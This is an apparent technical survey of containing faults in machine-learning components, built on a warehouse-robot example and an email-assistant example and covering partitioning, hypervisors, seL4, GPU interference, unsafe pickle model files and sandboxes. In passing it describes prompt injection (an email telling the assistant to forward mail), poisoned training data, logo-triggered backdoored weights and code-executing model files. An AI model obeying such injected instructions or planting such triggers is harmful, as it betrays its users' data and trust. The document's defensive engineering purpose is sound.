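# Architecture patterns that contain faults in machine-learning components

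## Why faults in a learned component have to be contained by the system around it

A learned component consists of a model trained on data and the software that runs it, and forms part of a larger system. Examples are the vision network in a car and the language model behind a chatbot. Such components make mistakes, people can attack them, and neither training nor testing can yet rule out either problem. Containment means keeping the effects of a fault inside a chosen boundary, so that a mistake in the learned component leads to a stopped machine or a bad draft rather than an injury or a leaked archive. An architecture pattern is a reusable arrangement of parts that solves a recurring design problem, and many containment patterns are older than the neural networks they now surround.

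Two invented systems illustrate the terms. One is a warehouse robot that carries bins along aisles where people also walk. Ten times a second, a neural network converts the camera image into a speed and a steering angle, which a conventional motor controller converts into currents in the wheels. The other is an email assistant built on a language model. It can summarise its owner's inbox, draft replies, search old mail, open attachments and send messages. Because the model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, it counts as an agent.

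A component's authority is everything it can read, change or set in motion. The robot's network has authority over two numbers, but they control the movement of a few hundred kilograms of metal. The assistant's model has authority over years of correspondence and can write to anyone in its owner's name.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or other cause of an error, and an error is a wrong internal state. A failure is wrong service as seen from outside the system. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors disappear inside the system without causing a failure.

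Suppose the robot's training images show hardly anyone crouching. This gap in the data is the fault, and it stays dormant while everyone stands. When a worker kneels to tie a shoe, the activity inside the network matches that for an empty aisle, which is the error. The network's failure is the resulting command to drive at full speed. That command is an external fault for the motor controller, and if the controller executes it, the sequence of fault, error and failure repeats one level up and ends in a collision. If a laser scanner cuts the motor current in time, the network has still failed, but its failure is contained before the whole system fails, and nobody is hurt.

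Attacks fit the same scheme. Avižienis and colleagues treat an attack as a malicious external fault that usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attack do harm. For example, when an email carries hidden instructions, the email is the external fault and the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear is the vulnerability.

The scheme's notion of "wrong service" fits learned components badly because it assumes that somebody wrote down what right service is. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. No document defines what a kneeling worker looks like in pixels. It is much easier to write down what the robot as a whole must never do, such as drive on with an obstacle half a metre ahead, and this is a good reason to draw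 the boundary outside the network.

### What goes wrong, and what comes out

Even a well-trained component makes mistakes on some inputs of the same kind it was trained on. The National Academies trace this ordinary statistical error to several sources. Distance, fog or poor light can make an image ambiguous. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, and people mislabel some images. A network may also learn to rely on an accidental correlation. For example, one system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

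Input that differs from the training data causes a separate problem, called distribution shift. The training set may miss part of the operating domain, the conditions the component is designed for. It may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. The mix of cases may also change after delivery, so that rare cases become common, for example when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to a hospital that treats mostly veterans. Detectors for novel input also make mistakes.

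Attackers can cause errors on purpose. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) identifies 78 risks and ranks misleading inputs first in its top ten. To create one, an attacker computes changes to an input, often tiny, to make the model give a wrong answer. Tampering with the training data ranks second. The list also includes tampering with a base model that other developers adapt to their own tasks, which plants the attacker's behaviour in every system built on it. The RAND study *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) judges training data the greatest overall risk in generative AI, because poisoned data leave a weakness that spreads with every deployment.

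Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. Alhajjar and colleagues count the context window (the text a model works from at a given moment) and the retrieval systems that fetch documents into it among the major points of exposure. For the email assistant, anyone who knows the owner's address can put text into the context window.

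Finally, a learned component contains a lot of ordinary software, such as image decoders, file parsers and drivers, and this software has bugs. Some bugs only slow the component down or crash it, but others let an attacker run their own code with the component's privileges.

The system around the component never meets these causes directly. It meets whatever crosses the interface.

| Kind of fault | Warehouse robot | Email assistant | What leaves the component |
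|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statistical error | Full speed towards a kneeling worker | A reply to the wrong one of two contacts with the same surname | A wrong value |
| Input unlike the training data | A new floor coating reflects the lamps | Mail in a language that was rare in training | Wrong values, often a long run of them |
| Deliberately misleading input | A printed pattern hides a crate from the network | A scam worded to pass the model's spam check | A wrong value that suits the attacker |
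| Tampered training data or weights | The network speeds up whenever a certain logo is in view | The downloaded model file carries code that runs on loading | A wrong value on cue, or hostile code |
| Prompt injection | Does not arise, since the network takes no text | A message tells the model to forward last month's mail | A harmful request |
| Bugs in the surrounding software | A memory leak delays the steering commands | A malformed attachment crashes the parser or takes it over | A late value, nothing, or hostile code |

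Silence is the easiest of these failures to handle, because the next component can detect that nothing has arrived. Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems therefore prefer parts that fail by stopping. Learned components mostly fail by outputting a plausible but wrong value on time, so the next component might receive a steering angle of twelve degrees with nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

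Serban observed in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* that when one network does the whole job from camera to steering, the only fault detection left is checking whether the network is still running. Serban also held that range checks on the output are impossible, because an object recogniser's possible answers cover roughly everything in the world. That is true of labels, but a speed has a range that can be checked with almost no computation. The check will still miss a wrong speed that falls inside the range.

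### Why better training does not settle the matter

Training cannot remove every fault from a learned component. The National Academies found significant error rates in these components, both because sensors capture only part of the scene and because learning is statistical by nature. More training would not enable a camera to detect something hidden behind a pallet, for example. The National Academies also concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events.

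Accuracy is much lower under attack. The 2025 report noted that the field had not reached a robust accuracy "much more than 70 percent" on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark with a public leaderboard for image classifiers hardened against attack. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly after a standard battery of four attacks. RobustBench's largest track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

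Newer results are only slightly better. The top model on RobustBench, from 2024, classifies 73.71% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.68% of unaltered pictures. An undefended network scores 0.0% under attack and 94.78% on unaltered pictures, so the defences help a great deal, but the best model still gets roughly one picture in four wrong under attack. Progress has also slowed. A model from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack and one from October 2020 scores 65.87%; the next eight points took almost four years. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 98 defended models in this track and found none from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same model first. Bunzel reports a higher score, 75.28%, for a different model, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% under an attack adapted to its defence.

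Progress may have stalled partly because researchers moved on to other problems, and sorting tiny photographs into ten classes is very different from operating in a warehouse. Still, this is close to the easiest version of the task, and the attacker is tightly restricted.

Training a model to resist attacks also tends to increase its error on ordinary inputs. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.50%, so the robust models make more than twelve times as many mistakes. Some of the gap comes from comparing different network designs, but the defended models in this track are still 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design.

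The National Academies report that formal methods can certify robustness only against narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Tests of how a component handles novel input are reliable only if the test data vary in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment. Alhajjar and colleagues sorted the weaknesses of generative models into 31 classes and found that many can be only partly patched, because they come from statistical learning itself and persist from one model version to the next. They recommend architectural safeguards, which they say may reduce a vulnerability without removing it.

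The accuracy of a learned component still matters. The National Academies want learned components redesigned to maintain a verified level of accuracy across their whole operating domain. The Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design, including by containing them.

### Frequency, escape and reach

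Splitting the risk shows where containment can act. For each kind of fault *k*, let *f* be how often it makes the component fail in a given period, *p* the probability that such a failure crosses the boundary, and *D* the average damage once it has crossed. The expected damage in that period is then

R = Σₖ fₖ · pₖ · Dₖ

Better training lowers *f*, while containment lowers *p* and *D*. Avižienis and colleagues call the complement of *p* the coverage of a protective mechanism, meaning the probability that it works given that the fault or error has occurred. The sum runs over kinds of fault because coverage differs so much between them; for example, a timeout that catches every crash won't catch a wrong steering angle.

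Some made-up numbers show how each factor affects the expected damage. Suppose the robot's network gives a dangerous command 20 times in a thousand hours, the laser scanner misses 5% of these, and an average collision costs €10,000. The expected damage is then €10,000 per thousand hours. Retraining the network to halve its failures would reduce that to €5,000. Using a scanner that misses only 1% instead would reduce it to €2,000. Capping the speed instead, so that an average collision costs €1,000, would reduce it to €1,000 without changing the network.

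Nor does a very low error rate make *f* negligible when a component acts all day. At ten commands a second over a sixteen-hour day, the network issues 576,000 commands, so an error rate of one in a million still means a wrong command about every second day. (Successive images resemble each other, so real errors would come in bunches: fewer incidents, but longer ones.)

The formula needs care when an attacker is involved, because how often the component fails then depends on the attacker's persistence. Someone who has found one email that works can send it to a thousand assistants. The value of *p* also gradually rises as attackers probe for gaps. The worst damage the component could cause is more stable, because it depends on what the component is authorized to do. This is a reason to decide on that authority early.

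Estimates of *p* are easy to get wrong even without an attacker. Avižienis and colleagues write that coverage falls short either because the protective mechanism has faults of its own or because its designers assumed the wrong faults. For instance, they may have assumed that a broken part stops sending output when it actually sends erratic output, or that two parts fail independently when one cause can disable both. A boundary can also be too cautious. A robot that halts for every shadow is safe but can't do its job, and Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety as goals that can conflict.

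### Where the patterns come from

Most of the patterns come from two bodies of engineering work. The older is fault tolerance, which Avižienis and colleagues define as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. They distinguish it from preventing faults and from removing them. Training and testing serve to prevent and remove faults in a learned component, while fault tolerance deals with the faults still present by detecting the errors they cause and then recovering.

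The same paper defines trust as accepted dependence. The less a system does to tolerate a part's failures, the more it trusts that part, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. By this definition, a motor controller that executes every command trusts the network completely. Adding the laser scanner shifts much of that trust to the scanner, which becomes a trusted part, meaning that the safety argument depends on its correctness.

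The other tradition is protection in computer security, and its classic statement is from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, dealt with machines that many people shared and asked how to keep each user's programs away from everyone else's data. The paper's first section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles:

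- Economy of mechanism: keep the protecting part small and simple. Normal use never exercises an unwanted access path, so people have to find it by inspection, and they can only inspect something small.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown.
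- Open design: let the protection rest on keys or passwords and never on attackers' ignorance of how it works.
- Separation of privilege: require two keys, held apart, where that is feasible. The email assistant could need its owner's approval before a message leaves the company.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the authority the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it tells the designer where to put the "firewalls".
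- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible between users, because anything shared can carry information from one to another.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy to use, or people will apply it wrongly.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines confinement, which means letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Fifty years later, the owner of an email assistant wants roughly the same thing.

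Fault tolerance deals with chance failures, so it can use failure rates and copies that fail independently, while security deals with an attacker who looks for the one case the designers missed. A learned component needs both, because dirt on a camera lens and a sticker designed by an attacker can trigger the same weakness.

Pattern catalogues have since applied these ideas to machine learning. In *Studying Software Engineering Patterns for Designing Machine Learning Systems*, Washizaki, Uchida and colleagues (2019) collected 33 patterns and anti-patterns from 38 documents. One is called "Isolate and Validate Output of Model", and another separates business logic from the learned component so that a failure in one does not spread to the other. They also wrote to more than 760 developers; nine replied, most of whom worked ad hoc. In *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems*, Heiland, Hauser and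 Bogner (2023) found 70 patterns, 36 of them adapted from older software. Only nine concerned security or safety, and 51 had no more than two mentions in the literature. A catalogue entry shows that someone recommends a design, but not how many failures the design stops.

Serban presented no finished patterns but sketched the most direct way to apply fault tolerance, in which the network makes proposals and a separate executor is responsible for safety. The network then needs only simple checks, such as a watchdog that detects when it stops running, but the executor becomes more complex. McGraw and colleagues applied ten security principles descended from Saltzer and Schroeder's to machine learning and found that some do not transfer cleanly. For example, an attacker can use a classifier's reports of low confidence to construct misleading inputs, even though such reports seem to be how an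 unsure classifier should fail securely.

Dividing a machine-learning system into compartments is also difficult. McGraw and colleagues warn that the stages of a machine-learning pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, even though they look like natural ones, and that designers have to draw these boundaries separately. A trust boundary is a line across which the system must check data or requests. Many container set-ups common for machine learning at the time put everything in one large container with no boundary inside it.

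## Partitioning memory, processor time and hardware

The most direct way to contain a learned component is to give it its own computer. Aircraft makers long did this with the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system. A fault in one was unlikely to reach another because the computers shared very little. However, separate computers take up space, add weight, use power and need maintenance. A large airliner had up to 50 processors in its major functions, according to *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999). When several functions share one machine, a faulty one can overwrite another's memory or monopolise the processor. Partitioning prevents this by giving each function a partition, which is a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices that other software on the machine cannot disturb.

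Suppose the warehouse robot has room for only one board, which must run the neural network, the motor control software and a monitor. The network also needs a full Linux system, a camera driver and an inference framework (the library that executes a trained model). Rushby points out that if a fault in unimportant software can spread to important software, engineers have to build both to the standard of the important one. That is impractical for Linux and an inference framework.

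### As if each function had its own machine

Rushby's "Gold Standard" compares the real system with an ideal one in which each partition has its own processor and peripherals, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions. The real system should contain faults as effectively as the ideal one would. Because software can't be tested on the ideal system, Rushby adds an alternative version, which requires that software in one partition behave and perform the same regardless of what software in the others does. If this holds, developers can test the control software with the network's partition empty and rely on the results after the network is added. The rule needs an exception for intended messages, because a steering command is supposed to affect the control software. Car makers call a similar goal freedom from interference, meaning that no failure cascades from one element into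 another and breaches a safety requirement.

Separation in space means that software in one partition cannot change another partition's code or private data, or command its devices. Separation in time means that software in one partition cannot affect the service that other partitions get from a shared processor or bus, including how promptly and regularly they get it. If the shared processor breaks, every partition on it stops. Rushby leaves that problem to duplicate hardware, since a function with its own computer would be just as exposed to a processor failure.

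### Memory and devices

Rushby recounts that the spacecraft Phobos 1 was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. A memory management unit (MMU), a circuit between the processor and the memory, prevents this kind of accident. When the processor is in "user" mode, the MMU checks every address a program uses against a table. If an address is outside the program's own region, the processor stops the program and hands control to the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system. Only the kernel can change the tables. To switch partitions, it saves the contents of the processor's registers, loads those of the next partition and activates that partition's table.

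Most processors present device controls as memory addresses, so the same tables determine which partition can command which device. Only the robot's control partition gets the addresses of the motor interface. If two partitions need the same device, a small management partition can control it and check their requests. The Clementine spacecraft had no such check on one of its buses. A software fault sent garbage over the bus, and an attached device treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

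Direct memory access (DMA) can bypass the MMU. Cameras, disks and accelerators move a lot of data, so they read and write memory themselves, often without any check on the addresses. If a faulty driver in the network's partition gives the camera the wrong destination, the next picture can overwrite the control software. Rushby suggested hard-wiring some of the device's address lines, or putting the device on a private bus. Many current chips have an IOMMU (a System MMU on Arm chips), which checks the addresses that devices use. It protects the other partitions only if trusted software, rather than the network's own driver, sets its tables.

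The kernel can pass intended messages between partitions by copying each one across or by setting up a buffer that one partition can write to and another can read. The receiver has to assume that the sender may write anything to a shared buffer whenever the sender runs. On a machine with several cores, both partitions can run at the same time, so the control software should copy a command out of the buffer before checking it. Otherwise, the neural network could change the command between the check and its use.

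### Time slots, and a network that overruns

Memory protection does not stop a program stuck in a loop from using up processor time, so processor time needs a separate mechanism. Usually, the kernel follows a fixed schedule that gives each partition set slots in a repeating cycle, such as 20 ms in every 100 ms in Rushby's example. A partition can schedule its own tasks in any way within its slots. The avionics standard ARINC 653 uses such slots and also defines the calls through which applications reach the operating system. However, Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a passage saying that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning.

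Suppose the robot's board has one processor core and a 100 ms cycle. The network gets 60 ms, the monitor 10 ms and control 20 ms, which leaves 10 ms for switching between partitions and later additions. The camera takes a picture at the start of each cycle. The network normally takes 50 ms to turn the picture into a command, but this time it takes 75 ms.

| Time in the cycle | Partition | Normal cycle | Cycle with the overrun |
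|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 ms | Network | Posts a command at 50 ms | Is still computing at 60 ms, when the kernel stops it |
| 60–70 ms | Monitor | Finds a new command and checks it | Finds no new command and reports this to control |
| 70–90 ms | Control | Carries out the command | Slows the robot down |
| 90–100 ms | Spare | Idle | Idle |

The kernel sets a timer before it starts the network. At 60 ms the timer interrupts the processor, the kernel saves the network's registers, and the monitor starts on time. If each program simply ran until it finished, control would start at 85 ms instead of 70 ms, or never if the network hung. In the partitioned robot, a hung network wastes its own 60 ms in every cycle and takes nothing from the others. (This assumes that it holds no lock on a device they need, which is another reason to give shared devices to a management partition.)

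The designer still has to decide what happens to the unfinished work. If the kernel resumes the network where it stopped, the late command is ready at 115 ms. Control can use it at 170 ms, when the picture it is based on is 170 ms old instead of the usual 70 ms. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot has moved about 25 cm since the camera took that picture. The network also starts on its next picture 15 ms late with only 10 ms of slack, so it overruns again and catches up in the third cycle.

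If the kernel instead restarts the network with a new picture in every cycle, the next command arrives on time, but a network that always needed 75 ms would never finish a picture. Either way, each command should carry an expiry time so that control can reject stale ones. Rushby describes a scheme of this kind by the engineer Hermann Kopetz.

Fixed slots waste some processor time, because no other task can use what the network leaves over. They also work poorly for tasks that run at very different rates. If control had to run every 20 ms, the network's 60 ms would have to be split into five 12 ms slots, and the extra switches would take up more processor time.

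### Hypervisors and separation kernels

All of this depends on the software that sets the tables and the timer, so that software is a trusted part. Ordinary Linux also keeps programs apart, but using it makes the safety argument depend on a very large operating system. Rushby's alternative is a minimal kernel, with separate operating-system services inside each partition. A type-1 hypervisor works this way. It runs directly on the hardware and gives each partition a virtual machine, so the network can run on Linux while the control software runs on a small real-time operating system. A separation kernel is even smaller and does little beyond keeping partitions apart and controlling the channels between them.

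seL4 is a small kernel that can serve in either role, and it comes with unusually strong evidence. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4* (2010), described 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, with a computer-checked proof that the C code does what its specification demands. Further proofs, which Heiser (2026) summarises, establish that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. In other words, a suitably configured seL4 stops a program from reading or changing what it has no permission for, and from denying others their resources. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that the company Proofcraft had proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors, which completed the set of isolation proofs there. On ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proofs extend to the compiled program, so a compiler bug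 cannot undermine them.

The proofs also rest on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the start-up code, the handwritten assembler and the handling of caches and address-translation buffers as places where faults may remain. People review these parts by hand. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describes one such fault on 32-bit Arm, where a cache operation requested with an outdated permission for a piece of memory could crash the whole system. Verified configurations had the bug too, because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct.

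For a learned component, devices are a larger gap in the proofs. The confidentiality proof that NICTA (2013) presented required DMA and device interrupts to be off. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still excludes the IOMMU, which translates addresses for devices, from every verified configuration. A vision network can hardly do without DMA, since its camera and accelerator both use it, so the robot's designers would have to argue separately that the IOMMU settings are right.

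There is also less evidence for the partitioning of processor time. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another from how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems reports proven upper bounds on how long kernel operations take on one older processor, the ARM11. seL4's extensions for mixing critical and uncritical real-time tasks have been proven functionally correct on 64-bit RISC-V. According to the release notes, the proof for 64-bit Arm is ongoing.

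### Accelerators, memory traffic and varying inference time

Changing a program's scheduling priority can be enough to fix some interference. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a neural network for fusion control missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four busy programs ran on the same processor core. Giving the network real-time priority fixed this. Giving a network its own core does not always prevent interference. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that background programs still disturbed networks launched from a fully isolated core, because the programs and networks used the same operating-system kernel, driver and path to memory.

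Memory bandwidth is harder to divide. Robots often use chips on which the processor and the graphics processor (GPU) share one memory, and a language model reads nearly all of its weights from that memory for every token it writes. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran four typical robot and agent tasks, such as mapping obstacles, alongside a language model on Nvidia's DGX Spark. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU has separate memory, the model did not slow them. Each program on the DGX Spark stayed within its own memory region, so the MMU had no violation to block. The tasks slowed because the GPU had thousands of memory requests waiting at a time, which crowded out the few from the processor.

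Cutting the GPU cores available to the model from 48 to 8 barely helped the robot tasks, and the DGX Spark has no counters that show which program is using the memory bandwidth and no control that limits it. Pausing the model whenever a robot task ran also failed, because the pause took effect only after the current pass through the model. A pass takes about 70 ms for one token and 285 ms for one image, while the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. The worst-affected task missed 84.8% of its deadlines. The same problem would disrupt the 100 ms schedule above. The kernel can stop the network's program at 60 ms, but the GPU may continue work already in progress, and keep using memory bandwidth, during the monitor and control slots.

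Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, splits each pass between the model's layers. It estimates how much GPU memory traffic every running robot task can tolerate and still meet its deadline, then releases only as many layers as fit within that limit. This kept missed deadlines below the 2% target in all the tested combinations. This is useful for a robot that can tolerate an occasional late map, but it falls well short of Rushby's standard. Ripple also relies on modified inference software to pause the model, so an attacker who took over that software could presumably ignore the limit.

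Sharing one GPU among several networks causes further interference. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran one network at the highest rate it could sustain while steadily increasing the load from another, and counted late results. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides the computing units and the memory in hardware, gave the best isolation. Late results stayed close to zero with a medium-sized network, but some appeared with a large one. The partitions also cannot change size while in use.

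Small boards often lack that feature. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Martín and colleagues tried Green Contexts, a software method that reserves computing units but leaves the memory shared. Running two networks at once pushed the board close to its 20-watt limit, the GPU's clock speed dropped to about half, and both networks ran late. On a related board with more power available, isolation was nearly ideal. The networks were therefore also sharing electrical power, which a designer who divided up only memory and processor time would have missed.

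*PairSight* (2026) found that the slowdown on a shared GPU depends on which two operations run at the same time, so a designer also cannot measure one network alone and add a safety margin. A test with the other partitions empty no longer predicts the timing when they are in use, which undermines the main practical benefit of Rushby's alternative standard.

Other software can also slow the learned component. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a network that had to produce each result within 100 ms. On a processor busy with other work, it took 104 ms on average, and one result in a hundred took 165 ms or more. On the same device's GPU, under the same load, it stayed below 11 ms. This also happens on large servers. In *Blink* (2026), a file-compression program running beside a language model cut the model's throughput by a factor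 of 3.8, even though the model ran on a separate GPU.

### Two domains on one chip

*A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, 2019) combines these pieces in one design. A hypervisor divides the machine into two domains. The non-critical domain contains Linux, the neural networks, the GPU and the high-performance sensors. The critical domain runs a real-time operating system and has sole access to the actuators. It also contains a simpler controller and a watchdog that switches to that controller when the networks' output is late or missing. Only the hypervisor and the critical domain have to be trustworthy. The GPU is in the non-critical domain because its drivers usually exist only for large operating systems. This placement also means that critical software never has to wait for the GPU.

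The self-described "visionary" 2019 paper presented no finished system, but related groups at the same institute in Pisa then built several. In *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues moved the control part of the Apollo driving software from Linux to a real-time domain. Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues used a similar division on a drone that follows moving targets.

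*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements, from a system that used a neural network to balance an inverted pendulum. The hypervisor gave Linux and the network three processor cores and 2 GB of memory, and gave the safe domain one core and 256 MB. It also divided the cache and reserved memory bandwidth. Linux had no access to the sensors or the motor. It received the pendulum's state through one channel and returned commands through another, and the monitor checked that new commands kept arriving.

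The round trip through Linux took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, and the control period was 4 ms. The slowest of 10,000 samples therefore finished about 24 microseconds before the deadline, and 10,000 control periods last only 40 seconds. The network was also tiny, with 769 parameters. These measurements cannot rule out a missed deadline in longer use, but the design tolerates one because the monitor switches to the simple controller when a command is late.

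Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that drives along a corridor, and its design shows how hard it is to keep the trusted part small. The rover's safe domain also ran Linux, stripped down and without internet access, because the laser scanner and the robot software needed Linux. Neither the pendulum nor the rover ran its neural network on a GPU, so the experiments don't show how well the design copes with the memory traffic that Zhang and Ma measured.

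### A wrong value on a permitted channel

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways software failures can affect the rest of a system: the software delivers nothing, delivers something that was not requested, delivers too early, delivers too late, or delivers a wrong value. Partitioning helps with the first four. A partition has no channel for messages that the designers did not plan, and a fixed schedule prevents a late or silent neural network from delaying other software.

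Partitioning does not stop a wrong value from reaching control. When the robot's network fails to detect the kneeling worker, it posts a full-speed command after 50 ms, in the right buffer and with a valid expiry time. The command breaks no memory rule or time limit, so the partitions ensure that it reaches control intact and on time. To stop the robot, a monitor has to compare the command with something the network does not control, such as the laser scanner's distance reading. Partitioning prevents the network from overwriting that monitor or taking its processor time.

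## Sandboxes for model files, inference software and code written by models

The partitions on the robot's board suit a machine whose designers know every task in advance. The email assistant, by contrast, runs on a server or a laptop under an ordinary operating system, opens files from strangers, and may write and run a short program, for example to turn a spreadsheet into a chart. Its designers have to plan for an attacker controlling some of this software. Their main tool is the sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, system functions and networks a program can reach.

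### Model files that can run code

Some model files are programs, so they can introduce hostile code before the model is ever used. A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, but the software that loads it also needs a description of the network's structure. Python developers have long saved both with pickle, a format that can store almost any Python object.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and that loading the file executes them. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a Python function by name and call it, which lets a library run its own routine for reading weights. The format does not limit which functions a file may call, so the file's author can run any command on the computer that loads it. Even a company that downloads a model only to measure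 its accuracy executes the file before testing begins.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, classify model file formats by two properties. The first is whether the format is code-based, storing instructions as pickle does, or data-based, storing a description of the model. The second is whether the file is self-contained, with everything needed to restore the model, or holds only the weights, so that the user's own program must supply the network's structure.

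SafeTensors, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022, is data-based and holds only weights. Its loader does little beyond copying numbers into memory, so a file cannot trigger other actions by design. The loader could still contain a bug, although SafeTensors has been through independent security audits. SafeTensors will also load weights that someone has tampered with, for example to make the robot speed up whenever a certain logo is in view.

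PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but blocks any function that is not on a short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some library maintainers turn the restriction off so that their users' models load.

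Pickle is becoming less common in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later study excluded older models, which stay in use for years. Even among the new models, one that used pickle had 7.2 million downloads a month.

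Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan and warns users about suspicious ones. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 harmless models, it flagged 177 of them (25%). In their sample of 8,859 scanned files on Hugging Face, only 21 were labelled "unsafe", but about a third were labelled "caution", which is so common that it gives users little reason to stop. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, simulates a file's instructions without executing the sensitive ones, then uses the context to determine whether a call is a normal part of rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones, though the benchmark contains only attacks that researchers already knew how to build.

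A data-based format doesn't guarantee safety either if it restores a complete model. The description must then specify which objects the loader should build, and an attacker can exploit this. TensorFlow's SavedModel format is data-based, yet Digregorio and colleagues list arbitrary code execution as possible by design, because the stored computation can include powerful operations. They also examined loaders that restore whole models and are advertised as secure, and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that each let a file run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular framework. The practitioners they surveyed tended to trust such settings because of how the documentation described them.

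Inference software can run a model's own code even when the user has forbidden it. Some models come with Python code, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a setting that forbids running it. According to *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), two files in vLLM ignored that setting when they loaded parts of a model. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the developers fixed it in 0.18.0.

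All these settings are part of the software that might be faulty, which is a good reason to isolate the loading step as well. A team can open an unfamiliar pickle file inside a sandbox with no network and no passwords, convert the weights to SafeTensors there, and let only the converted file out. Any hostile code in the original then runs where there is nothing to steal, but it could still alter the weights, so the team has to test the converted model rather than the original.

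### Flaws in the inference server

An inference server loads a model, accepts requests and returns the answers. It constantly reads input from outside, some of it in complicated formats such as video. In early 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* described a flaw in vLLM that could let someone run code on the server by sending it images or video. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rated the flaw critical for the company's own AI products and traced part of it to an image decoder that vLLM had taken from other projects.

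The bug is in ordinary software, so training the model more would not help. The harm depends on what else the server's process can reach, which typically includes the weights, other users' requests, the keys to a document store and a connection to the company's internal network.

If the email assistant decodes attachments inside its inference server, an attacker who takes over the decoder gets everything on that list. The designers can instead run the decoder in its own process, with no network or file access. The process receives the attachment, returns a fixed-size block of pixels, and exits. An attacker who takes over this process can return the wrong picture, which the assistant has to cope with anyway, and can see one attachment that the attacker already had. The inference server still has to check the size of the block, but that check takes one line of code, compared with many thousands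 for a picture decoder.

### Four barriers

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a flaw in the kernel code that handles any of them may let a program escape its sandbox. The common types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they expose to the program.

The lightest barrier is a separate process with a filter on its system calls. On Linux, a program can use seccomp to give up calls it doesn't need, and the kernel then refuses them for as long as the program runs. The picture decoder needs only a handful of calls. A filter is less useful for code that an agent writes, because nobody knows in advance which calls the code will make, and a filter that lets every compiler and test tool run has to allow many calls.

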